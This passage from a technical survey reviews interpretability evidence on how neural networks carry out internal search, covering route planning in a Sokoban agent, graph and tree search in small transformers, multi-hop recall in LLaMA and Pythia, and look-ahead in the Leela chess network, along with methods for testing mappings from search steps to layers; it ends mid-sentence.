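Bush and colleagues tested longer stretches of behaviour on a separately trained DRC(3,3). They built 200 levels where the player could walk a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. They edited a layer to mark squares on the short route as never used and to set the direction on one square of the long route. Depending on the layer, the player walked the long route in 90% to 99% of levels and pushed the box along it in 56% to 81%. Random edits of similar size succeeded in at most 34%. In the examples they decoded, the rest of the plan had re-formed along the long route. This is better evidence of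 a search than a change in the next action would be, because the network built a new continuation from the edited part.

The mechanism also appears in other networks. In four more DRC(3,3) networks, trained from different random seeds, an automatic labelling method found short-term and long-term path channels, and the average kernels again extended routes forward and backward. Most of these networks also showed the competition between directions. The pattern is clear in averages over many kernels, but in the main network, most of the individual kernels for pushing a box down do not match it.

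The network can also be tested on larger boards, because its convolutional layers can process a grid of any size once a small probe replaces the original output stage. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that it solved zig-zag corridors on boards up to 15 × 15 but failed on those of 16 × 16 or larger, no matter how long it stood still first. According to the later analysis, extra time did not help because the activation fades as a route gets longer, and the route stops growing beyond 10 to 15 squares.

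If fading is the cause, stronger kernels should help. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2. The network then solved zig-zags up to 25 × 25 and a 40 × 40 version of the level with the fork, where it had previously managed only the 20 × 20 version. The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40 × 40 level as 1.4, but its detailed account gives 1.2 and shows that at 1.4 the plan gets stuck in a loop. The activations therefore have to be strong enough to carry a route forward but weak enough for pruning to remove it. A breadth-first search that stores one bit per square doesn't have to strike this balance.

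### How fast a plan grows

Bush and colleagues made their agent stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and used probes to read its plan after each tick. In all three layers, the plan predicted the agent's later behaviour more accurately over these ticks, and accuracy differed little between layers. Each layer therefore has its own version of the plan and keeps refining it. If each layer held the next step of the search, the plan in the top layer should be clearly more advanced than the one in the bottom layer.

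The plan also changes between ticks, so the network must perform more than one search step per move. In several levels, Bush and colleagues saw routes grow from two targets in the same tick. In others, the agent first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then redirected one of the boxes a tick later.

They measured speed more directly with a set of corridors. Each corridor has a box and a target at its far end and a second target at its entrance. The agent starts beside another box that it can push straight onto the entrance target, but this blocks the corridor. To avoid this mistake, the agent has to extend its plan back from the far end to the entrance before it acts. It solved at least half the levels without extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long. To reach the same success rate, it had to stand still for one move at length 6, two at length 10 and three at length 14.

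Each extra move therefore corresponded to about four squares. Because the experiment could add only whole moves, any constant speed between about 2.7 and 6 squares per move would fit these results. That range includes one square per tick, which is three per move. One square per layer update would be too fast, and one square per move would be too slow.

| Prediction or measurement | Squares per move |
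|---|---|
| One square per layer update, at one end of a route | 9 |
| One square per tick, at one end | 3 |
| One square per move, at one end | 1 |
| Corridor test, one end | about 4 |
| 20 × 20 level with the fork, each end | about 2, or 5 to 8 |
| Hard levels, net growth over the whole board | 1.4 to 2.0 |

The 20 × 20 level has two values because the source is inconsistent. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) write that the plan extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps. According to its caption, the picture they refer to shows the first tick of the second move, by which time the network had run only four ticks. Part of the distance probably came from the encoder's head start.

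The last row comes from Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), who counted all squares with a planned push. This count does not measure how fast one end of a plan grows, because it covers all boxes, includes moves late in a level and falls when the network drops part of a plan.

The kernels can extend a route by at most one square per layer update, which is nine squares per move at each end. All these figures are below that limit. One possible reason is that a square needs several updates before its activation is strong enough to affect the agent's choice. The results of the corridor test best fit a rate of one square per tick, but the test measures when behaviour changes, so it doesn't show that each tick adds exactly one square.

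### Pacing

The agent partly controls how many moves the network spends on planning. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every move reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of them starting in the first five moves. They argue that the agent does this to gain time for planning.

Plans are less accurate when a cycle starts than at comparable moments without one, and they improve faster during the cycle. On hard levels, the number of squares with a planned push grew by 2.03 per move inside cycles and 1.37 outside. When the researchers made the agent wait for six moves at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. They also replaced individual cycles with waits of the same length, and in at least 60% of levels the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 moves.

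The original agent could not wait, so the researchers trained new networks that could, at a penalty between 0.05 and 0.1, compared with 0.1 for a move. The networks waited more when the penalty for waiting was smaller, but the total time they spent waiting or in cycles hardly changed. Some cycles may still be accidental, but this result is hard to explain if most of them have no function.

Even with pacing, the agent often starts too early. Forcing it to stand still for six moves raised the solve rate from 76.6% to 81.3% on medium-difficulty levels and from 42.8% to 49.7% on hard levels. Performance dropped slightly with more than 16 such moves. In the levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too soon when it didn't have that time.

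The move number is therefore a poor measure of how far the search has progressed. If one agent paces for its first four moves and another pushes a box straight away, their plans may be at very different stages by move 5.

### A local rule without a step counter

A researcher cannot tell how far the search has got even from u, the running count of updates. A route grows from two ends, which can advance at different speeds, and four boxes with four targets make up to eight growing ends. One box may have a complete route while the network is still pruning a failed route for another. Pruning also shortens a plan, so a route can be six squares long once while it grows and again while it is pruned. Each push the agent makes also deletes a square from the plan.

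The agent's plan can also depend on how the board looked earlier, even when the current board and the number of updates are the same. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route after the first move, the agent planned a new route. When they instead removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent switched to it in some levels but kept the longer route in others.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found no correlation between how much thinking time helps the network on a level and how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm guided by estimated distance, examines on the same level. They also found no place where the network compares the values of whole plans, and concluded with low confidence that it does not search in that sense. The later study found a different kind of comparison, in which competing directions suppress each other across the squares.

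The evidence does support a rule for single squares. Let pₐ(v) be the activation for pushing a box in direction a from square v, and let v − a and v + a be the squares just behind and just ahead of v in that direction. Leaving out the gates and the differences between channels, one update is roughly

new pₐ(v) = g[ pₐ(v) + α pₐ(v − a) + β pₐ(v + a) + turns + board(v) − γ × (activations of other directions at v) ]

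where α, β and γ are positive weights and g keeps the result within limits. The α term extends a route forward and the β term extends it backward. The board term starts routes at boxes and targets and stops them at obstacles. Pruning needs no term of its own, because α and β pass on negative values as well as positive ones. The last term applies only to the short-term channels.

A mapping based on this rule has a separate variable for every square, direction and layer update, and requires each variable to depend only on nearby ones from shortly before. The kernels and the pruning experiments support this local dependence. They do not establish how far a route advances in a given tick, because none of these experiments inserted a piece of route at one tick and measured its length at the next. The rule also leaves out some behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels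 and cannot yet explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another.

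## Search steps that do not follow the order of the layers

In the Sokoban network, a later layer update need not hold a later stage of the plan. "Non-monotone" fits any such network, but the word covers four patterns with different consequences for a mapping:

| Pattern | Example on the ten-vertex chain | Consequence for a mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Layer 2 connects vertices 6 to 10, and layer 4 connects vertices 1 to 5 | A search from vertex 1 does not fit, but another algorithm may |
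| Repetition | Layers 3, 4 and 5 each work out the set {1, 2, 3, 4} | One state needs a cell that covers several layers |
| Uneven progress | After layer 3, one token holds a stretch of eight vertices and another a stretch of two | Each token or vertex needs its own variables |
| Lost answer | A probe reads "reachable" after layer 6, but the network outputs "not reachable" | The mapping must include whatever replaced the answer |

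As described earlier, steps repeat in Huginn's loops and progress unevenly in path merging. Reordered steps and lost answers are more serious problems for the claim that a network searches. Reordering may mean that the network runs a different search from the proposed one, and a lost answer means that the search did not determine the output.

### Joining the far end first

A network can compute a later part of a path at an earlier layer because joining path segments is associative: the grouping doesn't affect the result. Let [a, b] be a record that a path leads from a to b. Then

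([1, 5] ∘ [5, 6]) ∘ [6, 10] = [1, 5] ∘ ([5, 6] ∘ [6, 10]) = [1, 10]

where ∘ joins two segments that share an endpoint. A six-layer network could therefore finish the far half of the chain before it starts on the near half:

| Layer | New records | Breadth-first steps from vertex 1 that cross the same edges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [6, 8] and [8, 10] | 6 to 9 |
| 2 | [6, 10] | 6 to 9 |
| 3 | [1, 3] and [3, 5] | 1 to 4 |
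| 4 | [1, 5] | 1 to 4 |
| 5 | [1, 6] | 1 to 5 |
| 6 | [1, 10] | 1 to 9 |

This schedule is wasteful, because the first two layers could have processed both halves at once, but it gives the right answer. It departs from the order of the textbook search, which crosses the edge from 1 to 2 before any other. Each step still comes after the steps it causally depends on. Overwriting [1, 5] leaves [6, 10] unchanged, so either can come first, while [1, 10] depends on both and comes last.

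The network therefore runs an algorithm that joins segments, not breadth-first search from vertex 1. The steps of joining segments follow the order of the layers. In breadth-first search, the set of all ten vertices depends on {1, …, 9}, which no layer holds.

Regrouping takes few resources here because a chain of ten vertices has only 45 possible segments. It takes far more for a question such as who is married to the performer of a certain song. A network that combined "spouse of" with "performer of" before looking up the song would need a ready answer for every song it has learned about. In such cases, we should expect the steps to stay in order unless the network finds the answer without going through them.

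### Climbing a tree from the goal

In a tree, searching backward from the goal is easier than searching forward from the root, because a vertex can have several children but only one parent. A forward search has to choose at every fork, while a backward search has only one path to follow. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) points out that finding the path from root to goal requires first finding the path from goal to root and then reversing it. A model that writes out its reasoning can do this in two visible stages, but a model that must immediately name the first vertex after the root has to trace the path from the goal back to the root within a single forward pass.

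*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) examines a transformer in this position. It has six layers, one attention head per layer, and 1.2 million parameters. The prompt lists the edges of a binary tree with 16 vertices, then names a leaf as the goal, then the root. The network must output the path from the root to the goal, one vertex at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it produced the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

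The head in the first layer copies the parent of each edge into the token of the child, and also copies the goal into the last token. In each later layer, the head finds the edge whose child is the vertex the search has reached and copies that edge's parent into the last token, so the search climbs one level per layer, for up to five levels. The network outputs the path in the opposite order, starting with the vertex next to the root, which it found last. For a search that starts from the goal, the steps map onto the layers as regularly as in a value iteration network.

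To test whether each head finds a particular vertex, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the head's output with its output on a different tree. The two trees shared only the vertex that the head was supposed to find. For the head in layer 4, for example, this was the vertex three levels above the goal. The network performed nearly as well as before on paths of up to five edges, so the heads' outputs evidently encode that vertex and little else that affects performance.

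For longer paths, the network also uses prompt tokens that carry no information it still needs, such as commas, as working memory. It copies other vertices of the tree into these tokens and climbs from each of them while it climbs from the goal. The last layers then merge the resulting path segments in the last token, much as in path merging.

On the ten-vertex chain, with vertex 1 as the root and vertex 10 as the goal, the last token would climb three levels, from vertex 10 to vertex 7, by the end of layer 4. If two spare tokens had started at vertices 7 and 4, they would by then hold the stretches from 7 to 4 and from 4 to 1, and two merges would complete the path. The stretch from 4 to 1 would thus be finished by the time the last token reached vertex 7, whereas a single climb from the goal would cross it in its seventh to ninth steps.

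Brinkmann and colleagues used a probe to read the stretches from the spare tokens after layer 4, with an F1 score of 93% (F1 penalizes both missed and invented edges). They then replaced the contents of these tokens with those from another tree. The swap had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, almost none at five edges, and a clear effect at greater distances, where climbing from the goal alone is no longer enough.

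The heads in the last two layers do not fit this account on longer paths. When Brinkmann and colleagues treated them as climbing heads and swapped their outputs accordingly, the network gave wrong answers with high confidence. This is partly because these heads also favour children of the current vertex that are not leaves, a useful heuristic when the goal is far away. The analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although the training prompts listed them in random order. Preliminary observations suggested that the network uses different spare tokens for other orders.

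### A first hop that resolves too late

A question that combines two facts a language model has learned calls for a short search. For example, completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" requires one hop from the song to John Lennon, the bridge entity, and another from Lennon to Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 such questions and traced the hops through six models. They removed questions that a model could answer without the song or without the word "performer", because answering those would not require the bridge entity.

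The main tool, Patchscopes, copies an internal state into a second prompt designed to make the model describe an entity. If the model then describes John Lennon, the state counts as containing him. The bridge entity became readable in the early layers, at the last token of the song's title. As expected, the answer became readable later, by several layers on average, at the last token of the question. In the 32-layer version of LLaMA 3, the averages for correctly answered questions were layer 8.9 for the bridge entity and layer 13.5 for the answer.

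The order may also explain how a model can fail even though it stores both facts. If the first hop finishes late, the second has to happen in layers that may not store the fact it needs. Biran and colleagues tested this by copying a state from a later layer into an earlier layer on the same question and running the model from there. This back-patching sends the state through the layers in between a second time.

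| Model | Layers | Bridge readable, correct answers | Bridge readable, wrong answers | Wrong answers corrected by back-patching at the first hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% |

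The third and fourth columns give the average layer at which the bridge entity first became readable. This layer was clearly later for wrong answers in three models and slightly earlier in two. Pythia 6.9B had the highest rate of corrections even though its first hop was not late, so lateness can be only part of the explanation. The criterion for a correction was also lenient, because a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has almost 500 such pairs.

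A newer experiment suggests what the later layers lack. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. The training data also contained two-hop questions, but 5% of the facts appeared only on their own. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in two-hop questions during training. If the second fact was one of the 5%, its accuracy stayed near chance even after long training, although it had learned the fact.

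The first hop worked in both cases, with the bridge entity in place by layer 5, but the layers above had trouble. When the model recalls a single fact, the lower layers already find the answer, and a nearly linear map is enough to describe what the upper layers do with it. Training on single facts therefore doesn't train the upper layers to look facts up. They learn this only for facts that appear as second hops in training. This would also explain why back-patching helped Pythia 6.9B, since even when the first hop finishes on time, the later layers may not be able to use its result.

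Sharing weights largely removes the problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran a block of four layers twice, so that the second hop used the same weights as the first. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact had not appeared in a combination during training, and to 84% when neither fact had. On questions in ordinary language, accuracy was 79% and 66%, respectively. They also found that training the upper layers directly on internal representations of the missing facts helped, but this required an extra training stage.

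### Answers that become readable before the bridge

Two hops are too few to show much about order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops. On four-hop questions that LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the question's last token at layer 4.2 on average. The third, second and first bridge entities followed at layers 6.1, 13.2 and 19.4. The first bridge entity was readable earlier, at layer 5.6, at the last token of the starting entity's name, but on average this was still later than the answer. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity became readable before the answer, as usual.

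This looks like reordering, but it is unlikely to be the associative kind, because composing four relations in advance would require an enormous table. Liu, Liu and colleagues suggest that the model retrieves likely answers from the wording of the question, in parallel with any hop-by-hop reasoning, and that deeper attention layers then select among them. A guess based on wording doesn't depend on the bridge entities, so it can occur at any layer without violating the ordering constraint. Liu, Liu and colleagues required only that the model also answer each single-hop question correctly. Unlike Biran and colleagues, they did not remove questions that a model can answer from part of the wording.

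How much the early signal contributes to the answer seems to depend on the model. In GPT-J, an older and weaker model, corrupting the early layers at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the correct answer more than corrupting them at the starting entity did, and more so for questions with more hops. In LLaMA 3 8B, corrupting the last tokens had a much weaker effect than corrupting the starting entity. Yet LLaMA 3 shows the clearer inversion, since in GPT-J the answer to four-hop questions became readable at layer 9.5, well after the first bridge entity at 5.4. An answer can therefore be readable very early but have little influence on the output.

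### Look-ahead in a chess network

The most detailed evidence on the order of search steps in a network not trained for research comes from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. The engine combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out lines of play outside the network. Researchers have studied the network alone. It takes a position and outputs a probability for every legal move in one forward pass. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 24 attention heads per layer. Each of the board's 64 squares is a token, and every square can attend to every other. A move's final score depends only on the vectors at the piece's starting and landing squares.

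*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looks for traces of future moves inside the chess network Leela. The paper counts each player's turn as one move, so the first move is Leela's, the second is the opponent's reply and the third is Leela's again. From 900,000 chess puzzles, it keeps about 22,500 that Leela solves and a weaker version does not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook delivers checkmate on h4.

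For each puzzle, they made a second position by adding or removing a piece, or making a similarly small change, so that the best move was different. They then ran the network on the original position, replacing one square's vector at one layer with its vector from the changed position. In early layers, only the changed square mattered. In middle layers, the landing square of the third move (h4 in the example) became important, and in late layers, the landing square of the first move did. Replacing the third-move square's vector in layer 10 would on average cut a 50% probability of the correct move to about 13%. The most influential of the remaining squares had less than a third of that effect, measured in log odds.

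One attention head, number 12 in layer 12, carries information from the third-move square to the first-move square through a single attention weight. Setting that weight to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to at most 18%. The effect was much larger than that of setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together. Other heads follow the movement of particular pieces. Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the piece that makes the third move, so that they could not pass on information from the square where it lands. The log odds then fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. These heads probably help to work out what the piece would attack or defend from that square.

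A mapping from search steps to layers has to follow the order of steps in the algorithm, which can differ from the order of moves in the game. In look-ahead, the value of the first move depends on what the later moves achieve, so a conventional chess program evaluates the end of a line first and passes the result back to the start. A future move that matters in layer 10 and a present move that matters in layer 14 are therefore in the right order for look-ahead.

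A simple probe could also read the landing square of the third move from the network after layer 12 with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in a network with random weights. Jenner and colleagues do not claim to have found a search, since they followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several lines.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes could still read the seventh move's landing square more often than in a random network, though with low accuracy, and Cruz puts the limit of Leela's look-ahead at about that move. The head in layer 12 also carries information back from the fifth move. It responds to a pattern in which a piece lands on a square, the opponent captures it there, and the next move lands somewhere else. This pattern can span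 moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7. The same layer therefore handles moves at several distances into the future, so Leela's layers do not each correspond to a single move in the line.

Cruz also examined 609 positions with two first moves of about equal strength. Disturbing the third-move square of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line, so its choice depends on at least two continuations. When both lines matched the pattern, the head carried information back along each separately. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) decomposed Leela's attention and feed-forward modules into sparser components and also found parallel reasoning, which they relate to the design of the output stage. Cruz leaves open whether all this amounts to planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

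### Playing strength by layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, asked which move Leela would play if it stopped early. They set the contributions of all layers after a chosen one to zero and let the output stage read the result, a technique known as the logit lens. Each layer then has its own move probabilities and can play chess. In a tournament between these players, the ratings on the Elo scale were as follows, with the layers numbered from 0 to 14:

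| Last layer in use | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (encoded position only) | 351 |
| 0 | 609 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1,082 |
| 11 | 1,117 |
| 12 | 1,356 |
| 13 | 1,670 |
| 14 (whole network) | 2,268 |

Strength rises quickly at first, barely changes from layer 5 to layer 10 and then more than doubles. The second rise starts around the layer where Jenner and colleagues found that information about the third move is transferred from its own square. The timing fits because this information cannot affect the score of the first move before the transfer. But the last layer alone adds almost 600 rating points, so the transfer leaves much of the increase unexplained.

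The players at different depths also rank moves differently. Sandmann and colleagues compared each layer's ranking of the legal moves with the final ranking, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation stayed near zero through the middle layers and rose sharply only around layer 12. The spread of the probabilities hardly changed, so the later layers were not concentrating probability on a move that had ranked first early on. In one puzzle, the top choice went from queen moves to captures, then checks, then a quiet rook move, and the winning knight sacrifice ranked first only in the final output. Such changes are not evidence against a search, because looking one move deeper can completely overturn a ranking.

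### Correct moves that the last layers discard

In some puzzles, an intermediate layer ranks the winning move first but the final output does not. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. The same selection criteria yielded 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. They kept a puzzle only if Leela, shown the later positions of the winning line, gave each of its side's remaining moves a probability above 50%. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the winning line involves a sacrifice, and most of the correct moves are checks or captures. In 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles the network plays a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the puzzles end in checkmate.

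One explanation is that the network searched deeper, found an apparent refutation, and dropped the line, just as the Sokoban network prunes a route that runs into a wall. Losing the answer would then be a step of the search, although a mistaken one in these puzzles. Another is that the look-ahead reached the right result, but other preferences the network had learned outweighed it.

If the network had abandoned the line, traces of it should fade or stop supporting the correct move. Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found the same pattern. The third-move square was important in the middle layers, and cutting the single attention weight in layer 12 still lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.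 The effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, as expected, since the correct move had less probability to lose.

The point at which the network drops the correct move is also evidence against a reversal. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention operation and lost that rank in the final feed-forward network, which cannot bring in new information about an opponent's reply from other squares. An earlier attention operation could have brought in a refutation that affected the ranking only at that final step, but the look-ahead experiments show no sign of one.

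Leela also has an output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. But each estimate comes from a separate forward pass with the move already on the board. The result therefore shows that Leela can rank the two positions correctly after the moves are made, but not that it had already done so one move earlier.

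Sandmann and colleagues found direct evidence for the outvoting explanation. They used the evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, an older chess program, to measure how much each layer favours moves that, for example, make its own king safer or reduce the opponent's threats. Early and middle layers favoured aggressive moves, and late layers shifted towards safe ones. The researchers then added a fixed vector, computed from ordinary games, to the network's state at layer 13, which reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats. With this vector, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously missed and failed 129 that it had previously solved, while random vectors had much less effect.

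The recovery rate overstates how specific the intervention is. With the same vector, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved without it, so there was no lost answer to recover. Winning moves in puzzles tend to be aggressive, so steering the network towards aggression will produce some of them even if no layer had found them. Sandmann and colleagues did not identify how the network implements its preference for safety. They ran the causal experiments on one network, although other Leela networks also lose correct answers that earlier layers had found.

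Sandmann and colleagues ruled out the possibility that Leela had simply been trained to choose the safe move in the forgotten puzzles. Leela learns to predict how often the external search visits each move, and when they ran that search on these puzzles, an average of 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move. In 77.5% of the puzzles, layer 13 was closer to the search's distribution of visits than the final output was. Playing safe is sensible in ordinary games, and the network appears to do it even in rare positions where it is wrong. On the solved puzzles, by contrast, the last layer helps the full engine find the correct move with less search.

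The experiments suggest that other preferences outweighed the result of look-ahead, more than they suggest that a search reversed itself. They give weaker evidence that look-ahead found the lost move in each puzzle. About three quarters of the correct moves in the set are checks, and a similar share are captures, so a layer that favours checks and captures will often rank the correct move first. Reading a move from layer 9 therefore does not show that a search step put it there. Sandmann and colleagues tested this on forgotten puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and still had the correct move on top at layer 13. Cutting the one attention weight that brings information back from the third move removed the correct move from the top in 29.9% of them, so its rank in those puzzles depended on look-ahead through that connection. In the other 70.1%, its rank may have depended on look-ahead through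 other heads, or look-ahead may have played no part.

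## Testing a proposed mapping

Suppose a six-layer network correctly reports a path across the ten-vertex chain, and a researcher wants to know which layer completes each of the nine steps of breadth-first search. Each step could belong to any layer, so there are 6⁹ = 10,077,696 possible mappings. If no step can be in an earlier layer than the step before it, a mapping is determined by how many steps each layer completes, which leaves 14!/(9! × 5!) = 2,002 mappings. If the researcher must also choose which of ten tokens holds each state, the total without the ordering restriction grows from about 10 million to about 10¹⁶.

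With so many candidates, some will fit by luck. Suppose a wrong mapping has an even chance of predicting the yes-or-no answer after each swap. Its chance of passing ten swaps is then 1 in 1,024. If every mapping were wrong, about two of the 2,002 ordered mappings would still pass all ten, as would about 9,800 of the full set. The researcher therefore has to test the chosen mapping on swaps that weren't used to choose it. Because this second test has only one candidate, the chance of a wrong mapping passing ten new swaps is just 1 in 1,024.

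The new swaps should use new inputs, because a translation function trained on recorded states may have memorized them. They should also include new interventions. For example, if a researcher chose a mapping because swaps of s₃ worked, the new tests could swap s₂, or both states at once, since the mapping also predicts those results.

### A swap test on the chain

The simplified transformer of Ye and colleagues suits a worked example because each layer appends its output to a token's vector without changing the earlier entries. A researcher can therefore swap the first layer's output without altering the stored edges. Suppose a nine-layer network of this kind answers correctly on the chain. It might extend vertex 1's list of reachable vertices by one edge per layer, or triple the list's range in each layer and finish early.

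The source input is the intact chain, and the base input is the same chain without the edge between vertices k and k + 1. The model must determine whether a path leads from vertex 1 to vertex 10, and the correct answer for the base input is no. The researcher runs the model on both inputs, then replaces what the first layer wrote at vertex 1's token in the base run with what it wrote there in the source run.

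Let r be the number of edges that the list covers after the first layer, so r is 1 for one step per layer and 3 for tripling. The list from the intact chain is {1, …, r + 1}. It contains vertex k + 1, on the far side of the gap, exactly when k ≤ r. In that case the search continues from vertex k + 1, since all the remaining edges are in place, and the answer changes to yes. If k > r, the two runs have the same list, so exchanging them has no effect.

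| Missing edge | One step per layer: list before and after the swap | Answer | Tripling: list before and after the swap | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | {1}, then {1, 2} | yes | {1}, then {1, 2, 3, 4} | yes |
| 2–3 | {1, 2}, unchanged | no | {1, 2}, then {1, 2, 3, 4} | yes |
| 3–4 | {1, 2}, unchanged | no | {1, 2, 3}, then {1, 2, 3, 4} | yes |
| 4–5 or later | {1, 2}, unchanged | no | {1, 2, 3, 4}, unchanged | no |

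Only a missing edge at 2–3 or 3–4 distinguishes the two hypotheses. If edge 3–4 is missing, the tripling network needs just one more layer to reach vertex 10, by merging the list from the intact chain with vertex 7's list.

The same procedure can measure an unknown range r. The researcher moves the gap away from vertex 1 until the swap no longer changes the answer, and r is given by the last position where it did. Gaps far from vertex 1 serve as a control. If the swap produces a yes when the edge 8–9 is missing, neither hypothesis is right about the swapped numbers, which may contain a copy of the edges or the final answer.

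The exchange has to be limited to vertex 1's token. If the researcher exchanged the first layer's output at all ten tokens, the tripling network would answer yes wherever the gap was, because the lists of the vertices beside the gap would already include vertices on the other side. An exchange in the opposite direction, which gives vertex 1 in the intact chain the shorter list from a broken chain, also reveals less. Every edge is still in the input, so a network with spare layers can rebuild the list and still answer yes.

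### Skipping loops and comparing them

Looped networks allow simpler tests that need no hypothesis about the state. A researcher can leave out a loop and see whether the answer changes, or check whether successive loops do similar things. Zhang and colleagues prove that such tests are uninformative once the network has reached a fixed point. If G is the update that one loop performs and G(h) = h, then leaving out any number of later loops still gives h. Every later loop also has the same Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in the state affect the next state, and any diagram of the network's features derived from those states is the same too. These results therefore don't show what the network computed before it reached the fixed point.

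An approximate fixed point has nearly the same effect. If each late loop changes the state by at most ε, skipping k of them changes the final state by at most kε.

Skipping loops is also a limited test because all loops share their weights. If the network receives the same input in every loop, leaving out k loops at any point is the same as stopping k loops early. For example, two networks might each run for 12 loops on the chain. One advances one edge per loop and finishes after loop 9, so it can spare three loops. The other triples its range with each loop and finishes after loop 2, so it can spare ten. Leaving out a single loop harms neither network, so it doesn't distinguish them. The largest number of loops each can spare does, but that number is only another measure of convergence time.

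Zhang and colleagues found this problem in 64 looped transformers trained on parity or on adding one to a binary number. All had perfect accuracy at the training lengths, but their accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0% to 100%, and from 10% to 95% among networks that differed only in their random seed. Fifty networks solved enough examples to be tested by skipping a loop, and skipping one loop did not make any of them fail an example they had solved. The similarity between successive loops was unrelated to success on longer inputs.

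In the three groups of 16 networks in which they tested path independence, they also compared early measures, which track how the solved prefix grows, with late measures, which compare successive loops. Each measure used only sequences of up to 32 elements. The table gives its rank correlation with accuracy on longer ones:

| Measure | S₄ | A₅ | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early: speed at length 32 | 0.87 | – | 0.38 |
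| Early: share of the sequence solved in the usual number of loops | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Late: similarity of successive states | −0.02 | −0.77 | 0.01 |
| Late: similarity of successive Jacobians | −0.61 | −0.79 | 0.11 |

An early measure was the best predictor in every group. Late measures were also informative for the A₅ networks, because many of them never learned the task and their states stopped changing early, so high similarity identified the failures. The paper describes the outcome as accuracy at lengths 64 and 128 in one place and at 32 and 64 in another. If the second description is right, part of the outcome was measured at the same length as the predictors, which would favour the early measures. Either way, the comparison shows which measures predict a network's accuracy, and testing a mapping still requires intervening on the states before the fixed point.

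### Damage that spreads, and networks that repair it

Zhang and colleagues carried out such interventions on the networks that compute running products. They replaced the state at one position after one loop with a state from another input, ran the remaining loops, and recorded which answers changed. In both networks they tested, the replacement never changed an answer at an earlier position, in any of 72 combinations of position and loop. It caused errors at later positions that the network had not yet solved, but didn't affect those it had already solved. The boundary between solved and unsolved positions moved along the sequence at the speed they had measured from convergence times.

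The direction of the damage alone would be weak evidence, because any network whose tokens can attend only to earlier ones would show the same direction. The moving boundary is more informative, because it shows that the network depends on the earlier positions until about the loop in which the answer settles.

They also found that the attention in the block's first layer carries the result from one position to the next. When they damaged one component at a time, nearly all the harm to other positions came through that attention, about ten times as much as through the second layer's. Editing weights could not have revealed which loop does what, because every loop uses the same weights. When they altered weights chosen for their importance in certain loops, the damage was the same inside and outside those loops.

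Some networks undo changes made to their stored answers. Zhang and colleagues replaced the stored answer at positions that the network had already solved and measured how much of the damage remained there at the end, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.95 to 0.99 in the S₄ and S₅ networks and 0.02 in an A₅ network. They also copied the whole solved prefix from one input's run into another's after loop 16. The S₄ network kept at least 97% of the copied answers, while the A₅ network kept 2% and returned to the answers for its original input at 99% of positions.

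By the usual standard, the A₅ network fails the swap test, although it solves the sequence from left to right at one position per loop. Two different update rules produce that behaviour. Under the first, the network computes pᵢ once, when pᵢ₋₁ is ready, and then stores it. Under the second, it recomputes every position in every loop:

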